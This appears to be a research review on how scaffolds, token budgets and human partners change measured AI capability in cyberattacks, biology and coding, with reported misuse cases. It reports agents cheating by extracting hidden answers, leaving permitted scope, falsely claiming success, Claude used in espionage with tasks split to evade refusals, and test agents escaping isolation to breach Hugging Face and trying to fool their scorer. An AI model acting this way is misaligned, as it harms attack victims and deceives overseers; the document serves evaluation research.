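Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google, repeated these tests with Project Naptime, a scaffold that gave the model up to 16 steps to reason, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. The table gives average scores out of 1 for one of the two kinds of test.

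| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo's low score on the original test was evidently not due to missing knowledge. A debugger shows what a program is doing, which a human expert would also look up, but it doesn't explain how to exploit a flaw. The rise from 0.02 to 0.20 with extra attempts alone is much weaker evidence that the model had the knowledge, because all the successes in those runs were partial solutions, which a model could find just by varying the length of its answers.

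GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand point out that smaller models have trouble chaining so many tool calls, so a richer scaffold can cause new execution failures. They also noticed that neither prompt told the model that it had to exploit a flaw. Adding a sentence saying so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72. That sentence gave the model information, so the higher score doesn't show that the model could have worked out what the task required on its own.

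The other reversal in the same study is less impressive than it looks. The top score on harder memory tests rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but a different model had scored the 0.24, and GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16. Glazunov and Brand had also improved crash detection, which alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score to 0.32. Naptime raised it only to 0.36. The scaffold made a larger difference over 20 attempts, where the score was 0.76 with it and 0.42 without it. Some of the programs had an unintended easy solution, and with that solution removed the scores were 0.55 and 0.32.

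A higher score can also come partly from a change of model. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported a 95% success rate on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level capture-the-flag challenges, up from the 29% Google DeepMind had reported earlier. But DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0 on 81 tasks, while the new agent combined GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1-preview and had five attempts at each of 85 tasks.

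Their other results allow a fairer comparison because the model stays the same. With a scaffold close to the benchmark's original one, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in a single attempt and 43 within ten attempts. With the final scaffold, and GPT-4o also doing the planning, it solved 79 within five attempts.

The original scaffold showed the agent only its last five actions, cut each output to 500 characters and stopped after ten actions. Agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The final scaffold kept the whole history, allowed 30 turns, made the model reason before acting, and enforced a valid format for commands. It also came with extra software, some of it made for security challenges, which could have supplied missing knowledge. Removing the added packages lowered the full agent's total from 81 tasks to 78, whereas removing the enforced format lowered it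 to 73, so badly formatted commands seem to have mattered more than missing tools.

Leaked answers are another possible explanation, because agents sometimes guessed flags that belonged to other tasks. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, seven of them so quickly that those tasks may have been easy. They couldn't rule out that the model had seen some answers in training. Still, nine tasks are far fewer than the 53-task gap between GPT-4o's lowest and highest totals.

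### A smaller gain from a better starting point

Also in 2024, METR tried to estimate how much evaluators should allow for later improvements to an agent. It ran a series of agents on 195 tasks in programming, question answering and a few other areas. With the same basic scaffold, OpenAI's post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30%. Post-training changes the model's weights, and it probably taught GPT-4 more about following instructions than about computing, but the scores can't establish this.

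METR then improved the scaffold without changing the model that had scored 30%. With better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step, the success rate reached 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the gain may reflect human judgement, since the second model had learned from 8,947 human ratings of actions. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

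METR had partly chosen tasks on which its agents had some success, which could exaggerate the differences between agents. However, it tried only some of the known techniques and did not have full access to the model. It tentatively concluded that making an agent dramatically more capable isn't easy once the developer has competently trained the model to act as an agent.

### A cap on tokens

When the UK's AISI calculates time horizons for cyber tasks, it deliberately limits agents to a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these limits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

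The cap makes results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledged in May 2026 that it "understates what frontier models can do". Without the cap, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. It also solved the sixth every time when the institute removed the cap.

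A larger token budget doesn't itself supply knowledge of network security, so GPT-5.5's failures on that task under a token cap were not due to a gap it couldn't fill. It may have lacked some knowledge at the start, since an agent with a large budget can learn by trial and error during the run. Even then, a human partner would only have had to let it continue.

The institute also found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. A fixed cap therefore underestimates newer models more than older ones, and probably hides some of the progress between them. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and expects that a still larger budget would improve performance further. A later version of Mythos Preview did better on those attacks, but it had new weights, so the improvement can't be attributed simply to a larger budget.

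Spending can also make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. In May 2026, after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious software flaws than their 2025 level. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares security agents by cost as well as success for similar reasons, and looks separately at where extra spending changes the score.

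### Forgotten reasoning in puzzle games

The clearest recent reversal is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple, harmless puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The games require only basic concepts, and people can solve all of them, so agents probably don't fail for lack of subject knowledge.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026. OpenAI examined the runs and found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised the score to 38.3%, while the model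 produced a sixth as much output. Neither setting gave the model any information about the games, so the failures they fixed were due to lost context.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, now reports two scores, one for its standard scaffold and one for an adapted scaffold. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's September scores as 62.7% on the standard scaffold and 99.9% on the adapted one. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

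Both scores are legitimate, but the higher one matters more for a dangerous capability, because someone misusing a model would choose the scaffold that works best. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended the standard setup, saying it keeps comparisons fair, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill to test.

The adapted scaffold let GPT-6 Astra use an ability that the older GPT-5.6 Sol mostly lacked. Sol scored only 38.3% with much the same settings, though on a different set of games. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the scaffold's role.

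### Gains that don't carry over

A scaffold that greatly changes one result may do little for another. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divided the work among a manager that records verified progress, an executor that does one subtask with a fresh context, and an auditor that checks the outcome. Qwen 3.7-Plus filled all three roles.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Before | After |
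|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Work across several interfaces | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop work | 2.8% | 8.3% |

With the new scaffold, the agent completed most of the WeaveBench tasks it had previously failed, but it still failed more than nine in ten desktop tasks. Keeping better records and checking each step evidently weren't enough there, and the scores don't show what else was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 also improved, from 20.0% to 34.3% on a subset of the desktop tasks.

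A scaffold can also suit one model better than another. On WeaveBench, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at 41.2% of tasks in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, but only 13.2% in OpenAI's, Codex CLI. GPT-5.5 did better in Codex CLI, with 35.1% compared to 14.9% in Claude Code. An evaluator who tested both models only in Claude Code would have thought GPT-5.5 far weaker, and testing them only in Codex CLI would have reversed that conclusion.

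Adding components around a model sometimes improves its results by almost nothing. ARC Prize (2026) described a winner of one of its ARC-AGI-3 milestone prizes whose best run had all of its additional components switched off. Leni, a commercial agent system, beat its underlying model by 11 percentage points on spreadsheet tasks and about 15 on general assistant tasks, according to eWEEK (2026), but it also included specialist models that could have supplied knowledge. Adding a verification step by itself contributed only 1.5 points.

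### Successes that come from cheating

A higher score can come from cheating. When METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

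| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When the model cheated, its attempts could be counted as successes, counted as failures or left out, and METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures could underestimate its ability, since it might also have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

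METR also believes that the prompts in a scaffold and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A new scaffold might therefore raise a score just by making cheating more likely. When a model passes a test it used to fail, the evaluator needs to read the transcripts of the successes as carefully as those of the failures. If the agent passed because it found the expected answer in a hidden file, its success is no evidence that it had the knowledge before.

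### Will the next failure reverse too?

Published cases exaggerate how often failures reverse. A team that raises a score from 5% to 100% has a result to publish, while a team whose new scaffold doesn't improve the score may not write it up. Suppose researchers retest 100 failures and 10 of them reverse. If they publish 8 of the 10 reversals but only 9 of the 90 failures that persist, readers will see reversals in 8 of 17 reports, or 47%, when the true rate is 10%.

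Researchers also tend to report the best design they found. Turtayev and colleagues reached their score after weeks of changes to their agent. METR's 8-point gain is valuable partly because results like it often go unreported.

The cases are still useful for judging a particular failure, because the largest gains mostly came from removing a severe restriction. CyberSecEval 2 prevented models from reasoning, InterCode-CTF showed them only their last few actions, and ARC-AGI-3's scaffold discarded their reasoning. METR started from a scaffold without such obvious faults and gained much less. If an evaluator finds a restriction like these, there is a fair chance that removing it will turn the failure into a success. Further improvements are less likely to do so once such restrictions are gone.

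The effect of budget is easier to check. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so more tokens alone would probably not have turned their failures into successes. AISI's agents were still improving at 100 million tokens. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, a failure is weak evidence that the agent can't do the task.

Evidence from 2024 may be a poor guide to current models. GPT-3.5 Turbo could barely use Naptime, whereas recent models gain more than older ones from large budgets. The examples also come mostly from security, software and games, where an agent can try something and see immediately whether it worked. They don't show that failures in virology would reverse as often, since a wrong judgement about an experiment may not produce an error message.

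Researchers would get a less biased estimate if they chose a set of failures in advance, applied the same change to all of them and published every result. Governments have taken a step towards more systematic comparisons with a joint exercise by institutes from several countries, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The exercise included an analysis of different prompts in cyber tests. Its main purpose was to study the methods rather than rank the models, so the institutes had less reason to favour large gains.

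An agent that still fails after several changes doesn't necessarily lack the knowledge to succeed. Four of the InterCode-CTF tasks remained unsolved after all the redesigns, including one in which the agent explored several courses of action in parallel. The model may have lacked the knowledge to solve them, or the researchers may not have tried the change that would have helped.

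## Trials of people working with AI: which weaknesses they absorb

To see what a person adds to a model, a trial should test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model on the same tasks. Few trials include all three conditions. If a team succeeds at a task that the person and the model each fail alone, each supplied something the other lacked. If the model isn't tested alone, a team's success might only mean that the model could have done the work by itself.

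### One network, tested three ways

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 40 people eight hours each to find weaknesses in a simulated network. They matched the participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to work with an AI agent (Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). The same agent attempted the test once alone. Experts awarded points for each weakness a participant proved, with more points for serious ones.

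| | People alone | Agent alone | People with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 76 | 65.95 |
| Average number of weaknesses proved | 5.6 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 0 of 1 | 13 of 20 |

The 20 assisted participants scored no higher than the agent alone, but 13 of them got beyond the outer part of the network, which the agent never did. The agent kept working on a web application that produced many findings but no way further in. Twelve of the 13 got in through a different application, one of them after telling the agent to leave the first. The participants were using the same model as the agent, so the model could evidently exploit the second application. The agent's failure therefore looks more like poor planning than missing knowledge.

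The agent had only one run, though. Even with the same 65% chance of getting in as the assisted participants, it would fail 35% of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence that the agent helps people, but much weaker evidence that the agent does better with a person than alone.

Working with the agent may also have narrowed what people tried. Two people without AI reached the internal network by a route that no assisted participant managed to use, and only one assisted participant told the agent to try it. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

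### Hacking contests and novices

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents at a 24-hour university capture-the-flag contest. The best agent solved 12 of the 17 challenges by itself, which would have placed it second. The 41 players in the study could use the same Claude models through a chat assistant, yet most teams did worse than that agent. Tang and colleagues attribute this largely to the players, who often gave the assistant too little information. Players usually ran the commands it suggested without examining them, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. The median time between a suggestion and the player's message reporting the output was 23 seconds.

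The agent's developers then helped it with the five challenges it had failed, and it solved two more, which would have put it in first place. In one of the two, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its environment didn't have. A helper with relevant experience told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested searching the code more widely. Anyone could have fetched the file, but the two hints probably required some expertise. The helpers also knew this agent unusually well, and no control runs tested whether it would have solved the two challenges with more attempts and no hints.

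In a larger contest in November 2025, no agents worked alone. According to the organiser's report, Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 120 teams using AI agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of 958 human-only teams. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the advantage was only 70%, so much of the 3.2-times figure seems to come from teams that solved nothing. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports an advantage of 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. Teams chose whether to use AI, so part of the difference may be due to which teams chose it. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker results for less-skilled teams, which would fit the behaviour that Tang and colleagues observed.

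Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of 157 people for the UK's AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Half the participants could use 2025 chatbots. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, chatbots raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds, but the effects on completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first steps, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the chatbots gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue.

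A chatbot leaves the execution to the person, and these participants seem to have been poor at it. In April 2026 RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code with newer models, and it solved each in under an hour. The person in charge wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of security and stepped in only to work around hung processes, a fault that a novice can clearly deal with. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from letting the AI carry out the work.

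### Biology on a computer

In biology, people sometimes did worse than the models they used. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 biology novices questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several 2025 models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10% with only the internet and 41% with the models, while experts without AI scored 31%. But the models also averaged 41% by themselves, with a single prompt per question. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 25%, about half the 49% that a model scored alone. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult short questions, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model 21%. But a few participants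 had found some of these questions online, so leaked answers could explain part of that lead.

Questions like these require little long-term planning or tool use, so a human partner mostly helps by recognising wrong answers. The novices were bad at this. About 83% of those with models tried to check the models' output, but they averaged only about 45% accuracy on answers in which they reported complete confidence.

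The programming tasks are closer to agent work. On Fragment Design, the DNA-cutting task from ABC-Bench, novices averaged 0.17 out of 1 without models and 0.78 with them. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.96 alone in the original ABC-Bench study, so people may have lowered the models' performance here too, although the two studies used different sets of models.

### Novices in a real laboratory

A laboratory trial can't include a language model working alone, because somebody has to handle the equipment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. The participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that together modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their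 only training covered safety rules and how to use AI models.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but the result is weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models also got further on average, leading at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they succeeded in the cell culture task about six days sooner.

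A person without practical skill may therefore be unable to supply the execution that a model lacks. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, which would make sense if part of the difficulty was learning physical techniques that are easier to show than describe.

The models' mistakes also held people back. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The trial had no group of trained laboratory workers using the same models, so it can't show how many more people would have succeeded if they had had better practical skills or been better at spotting mistakes.

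### When people stop checking

In software, researchers can study people working with AI over years instead of hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of code changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. The researchers estimate that each developer's own use of AI accounts for a roughly 1.5-fold increase, and they can't say how much of the remaining increase is due to AI.

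The developers checked a smaller share of the code, so we can't assume they caught the AI's mistakes. The total number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total also tripled, roughly nine times as many changes had no human review. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

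Human review became a bottleneck, and the company largely bypassed it. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable changes to get from the first human review to acceptance. If the company had required a person to examine every change, output would probably have risen less. The steady rate of reversals could mean that the AI made few serious mistakes, that automated reviewers caught them, or that nobody had noticed them yet. He and colleagues caution that many defects don't lead to reversals, and that the reversal rate doesn't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. The study also has no comparison with AI working alone.

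Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes in 2,135 AI-related repositories. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the data by contributor removed this gap. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate dropped below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

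### Weakness by weakness

Tang and colleagues argue that light human intervention can fix many of the faults that stop agents. The trials support this much more strongly for some faults than for others. No trial measured how long each kind of fault takes to fix, so the repair times in this table are rough judgements.

| Weakness | What a partner must notice | What a partner must know | Cost in time | Effect of a partner in the trials |
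|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | An error message or a stalled program | Basic computing | Usually minutes | Often removed |
| Lost context | A missing result or a forgotten rule | What happened earlier in the run | Rereading notes and logs | Reduced |
| Early giving up | The agent has stopped with options left | Sometimes nothing, sometimes which options are worth trying | More running time, perhaps wasted | Removed in some runs |
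| False reports of success | A claim without proof | What would count as proof | Repeating the result | Reduced |
| Compounding errors | The first wrong intermediate result | What the result should have been | Checking every stage | Not measured |
| Bad plans | A long stretch without progress | A more promising route | Regular supervision | Reduced, mainly by experienced partners |
| Subtle domain errors | A plausible answer that is wrong | The subject | Expert review or a failed experiment | Mostly remained |

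Tool errors are the easiest weakness for a human partner to fix, as the hung processes in RAND's test and the blocked file in Tang and colleagues' contest show. The partner can see that something has stopped and can usually tell whether the repair worked.

A partner can often recover results the agent left out by asking for them. When two participants in the penetration test told the agent to check its reports against its earlier records, it found results it had omitted. Keeping the agent to its instructions was harder. Fifteen of the 20 people working with the agent tested systems outside the permitted area at least once, compared with two of the 20 working alone. In one run, the agent refused to test forbidden networks but later went outside the permitted area. In another, it offered a forbidden network as an option and treated the participant's choice of it as permission. A real attacker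 would not have to respect these limits, but these cases show how easily a partner can miss or even approve an agent's departure from its instructions.

Two other participants in the penetration test had agents that reported running out of options. One participant told the agent to keep looking, and it later reached the internal network. The other accepted the agent's judgement and stopped. Persisting helps only if there is something left to find, and a novice may not be able to tell whether there is.

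False reports of success were common even with a person involved. Experts rejected 25.5% of the findings that people working with the agent submitted. Some were real but duplicated other findings, while others claimed more than the evidence showed. When one participant tried and failed to reproduce a reported result, the agent corrected its work. Another agent described a suspected flaw as a full account takeover, although nobody had logged in to the account. The published totals imply that experts also rejected about 19% of the findings from people working alone. The rejection rates are fairly close, but assisted participants submitted three times as many findings, so the experts had far more false or duplicate claims to sort out.

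The trials provide the least evidence about compounding errors. None measured what share of an agent's slips a partner catches, which determined how much agent A gained from help. One penetration tester noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to investigate, and the agent found and fixed the problem. The tester knew from experience how long such an attack normally takes, and a novice might have kept waiting.

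Correcting a bad plan can take a lot of attention. The 20 people working with the agent intervened 1,131 times, about once every eight and a half minutes each, and almost half of those interventions told the agent what to do next. In Tang and colleagues' contest, players who knew little about security often got stuck on a wrong approach with the AI, as agents do when they work alone. A novice can set a time limit and tell the agent to try something else, but may not know which alternative is promising.

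Subtle domain errors are the clearest exception to the claim that people easily compensate for an agent's weaknesses. The novices in the biology trials tried to check the models' answers but were often confident in wrong ones. In a laboratory, the first sign of a mistake may be an experiment that fails days later, and even then the novice may blame their own technique. An expert could catch more of these errors but would already have much of the knowledge the model is supposed to provide.

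## Reported misuse with people and agents working together

Unlike participants in a trial, who have to attack the system they are given, real attackers choose their targets, build their own scaffolds, and can give up on a target that proves too hard. Reports of misuse show how these attackers share the work with a model, although most reports come from companies that sell models or security services and see only part of each attack.

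### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

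Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself, and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. People picked the targets and made the main decisions during an attack: whether to move from surveying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen logins to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. Anthropic gives two examples of how the time was divided:

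| Stage | Claude's work | Operator's work | What the operator approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and getting in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | Starting the attack |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | The data to take |

The operator's share of the time in these examples is only about 3% to 5%. The rest of the human effort presumably went into choosing targets, building the software and getting around Claude's refusals. Even so, an operator who takes two minutes to reject a hopeless plan might save an agent hours. Anthropic doesn't say how often the operators rejected what Claude proposed.

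Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining logins that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Checking whether a login works takes little expertise, but judging whether a document is secret or valuable requires more knowledge of the target.

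The attackers' software made up for other weaknesses in the agent by dividing each attack into small tasks, tracking progress and combining the results. Claude also wrote detailed notes so that work could resume days later. Dividing the work hid its purpose from Claude, so the attackers may have done it for that reason rather than to make the agent more reliable.

The estimate of Claude's share is hard to check. Anthropic based it on the number, speed and pattern of requests, but didn't publish how many tasks Claude and the operators each did. It could see only what happened on Claude, so any work the group did by hand or with other models would make Claude's true share smaller. The company also left out technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have used to look for the same attackers. It had a commercial interest in the subject, and argued in the same report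 that Claude's abilities are crucial for defence.

### Good plans, poor execution

The model can also plan an attack while a person tries to carry it out. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that exploited weak passwords to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in January and February 2026. The attackers used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan what to do next.

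AWS judged the AI's instructions technically accurate, but the attackers struggled when a target differed from the plan. They could run standard tools but couldn't debug a failed attempt or come up with another approach. They mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks and moved on to easier targets. They once gave a model a full description of a victim's network and asked how to reach systems they couldn't get into. AWS doesn't say whether the answer helped.

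The model seems to have had much of the knowledge in this case, while the people executed badly. But the attackers' notes show that some targets had already fixed the flaws the attackers tried to use, so an expert following the same plan would have failed against those targets too. An agent running the commands itself might have noticed the errors and tried something else, as the agent did in RAND's test with a person who supplied no meaningful security knowledge.

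The attackers still stole complete databases of login details from several organisations, because enough of their targets had weak defences. An evaluation that tested only whether they could break into a well-protected network would have missed this.

AWS could describe the failures because the attackers had left their plans and notes, including records of what went wrong, on a publicly accessible server. A model developer usually sees the conversations with its own model but may never learn whether the advice worked. Still, AWS didn't name the models used, and the notes may not cover everything the attackers tried.

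### Building the checks into the software

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, Claude carried out or coordinated attacks instead of just answering questions. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

| Attacker | Claude's part | People's part | Result |
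|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking activist targeting political organisations and media | Managed agents that surveyed targets and vetted findings | Chose targets and directed the agents | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Russian-speaking criminal targeting AI companies | Ran agents in parallel to look for ways in | Defined the scope for each target | Attacked about 30 companies in four days, but never reached the unreleased model they wanted |
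| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | Searched for unknown flaws, even while its operators were away | Developed the workflows and took part in intrusions | Targeted about 50 organisations and broke into several |

Some of these attackers had found ways to reduce the false reports that troubled the operators in 2025. The criminal's workflow retested each finding for working access before adding it to a report. The activist's agents vetted findings from several AI models. The Chinese-speaking group saved its targets, stolen logins and instructions between sessions, so an agent could continue from where an earlier one had stopped.

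An attacker only has to build such checks once. Publicly available agent software already provides much of the same scaffolding, according to Anthropic, and several of the operations used it. If an agent fails an evaluation because it loses its notes or reports a login that doesn't work, the failure may therefore be weak evidence of what an attacker with this software could do.

More autonomy also didn't necessarily mean more harm. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step.

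Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. This fits the criminals in another of its cases, who often may not have understood the networks they were stealing from and left the details to Claude. It fits the Chinese-speaking group less well, since the two students were studying at a school of computing and one had been an intern at a security company. The attackers AWS described got stuck even with AI help. Others might have got further because they let the model do the work, but the attackers, targets and models also differed.

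### Failures that nobody counts

A case report can show that a division of labour worked at least once, but not how often it fails. Suppose an attack works against one target in ten. A group that tries it on 30 independent targets still has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^30), and would succeed about three times on average. The handful of successes in the 2025 campaign could therefore have come from a method that usually fails.

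Anthropic doesn't explain why most of the 2025 targets escaped. The targets' defences may have held, Claude may have made mistakes, or Anthropic may have banned the accounts before the attackers finished. What a better model or a more skilled operator could have done depends on the explanation.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out for how well they orchestrate the work, and no longer for their technical skill. This larger sample still leaves out attackers Anthropic didn't catch and those who used other companies' models.

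These reports also can't show what the attackers would have managed without AI. The spies in the 2025 campaign might have carried out the same attacks by hand with more people and more time. If so, Claude saved them labour but didn't give them a new ability. Anthropic tries to estimate uplift by comparing the speed, scale and depth of operations with what they would have been without AI. But it has no group of similar attackers working without AI, so the comparison depends on its investigators' judgement of how many skilled people an operation would once have needed. Randomised trials do include a comparison group without AI, though their participants may be very different from real attackers.

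### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human partner. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous agents had driven the intrusion "end to end", but it didn't yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could attack software, and had made them less likely to refuse so that it could measure their full ability.

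OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from their first worker to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

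No person chose the target, approved steps or checked claims for the agents, which did much of this for each other. Agents posted results on the board so others could continue from them, and hundreds joined the attack after a second agent had reproduced the first way in. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned tasks. METR thinks that together they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but knowing how hard those milestones were would take further experiments.

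The shared board gave the agents the same advantage as a partner who saves an agent's progress. Once one agent completed a stage, they could all move on, even if individual agents were unreliable and many had failed at that stage.

The agents also misjudged how they would be scored. They wanted to pass tasks that many of them believed were impossible, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained the answers, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up that check, and that the agents could have just submitted the answers.

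A person who knew how the scoring worked could have corrected the agents in one sentence. Their mistake was understandable, because they had been told they would fail if they didn't use the intended method. It didn't come from a gap in their knowledge of network security.

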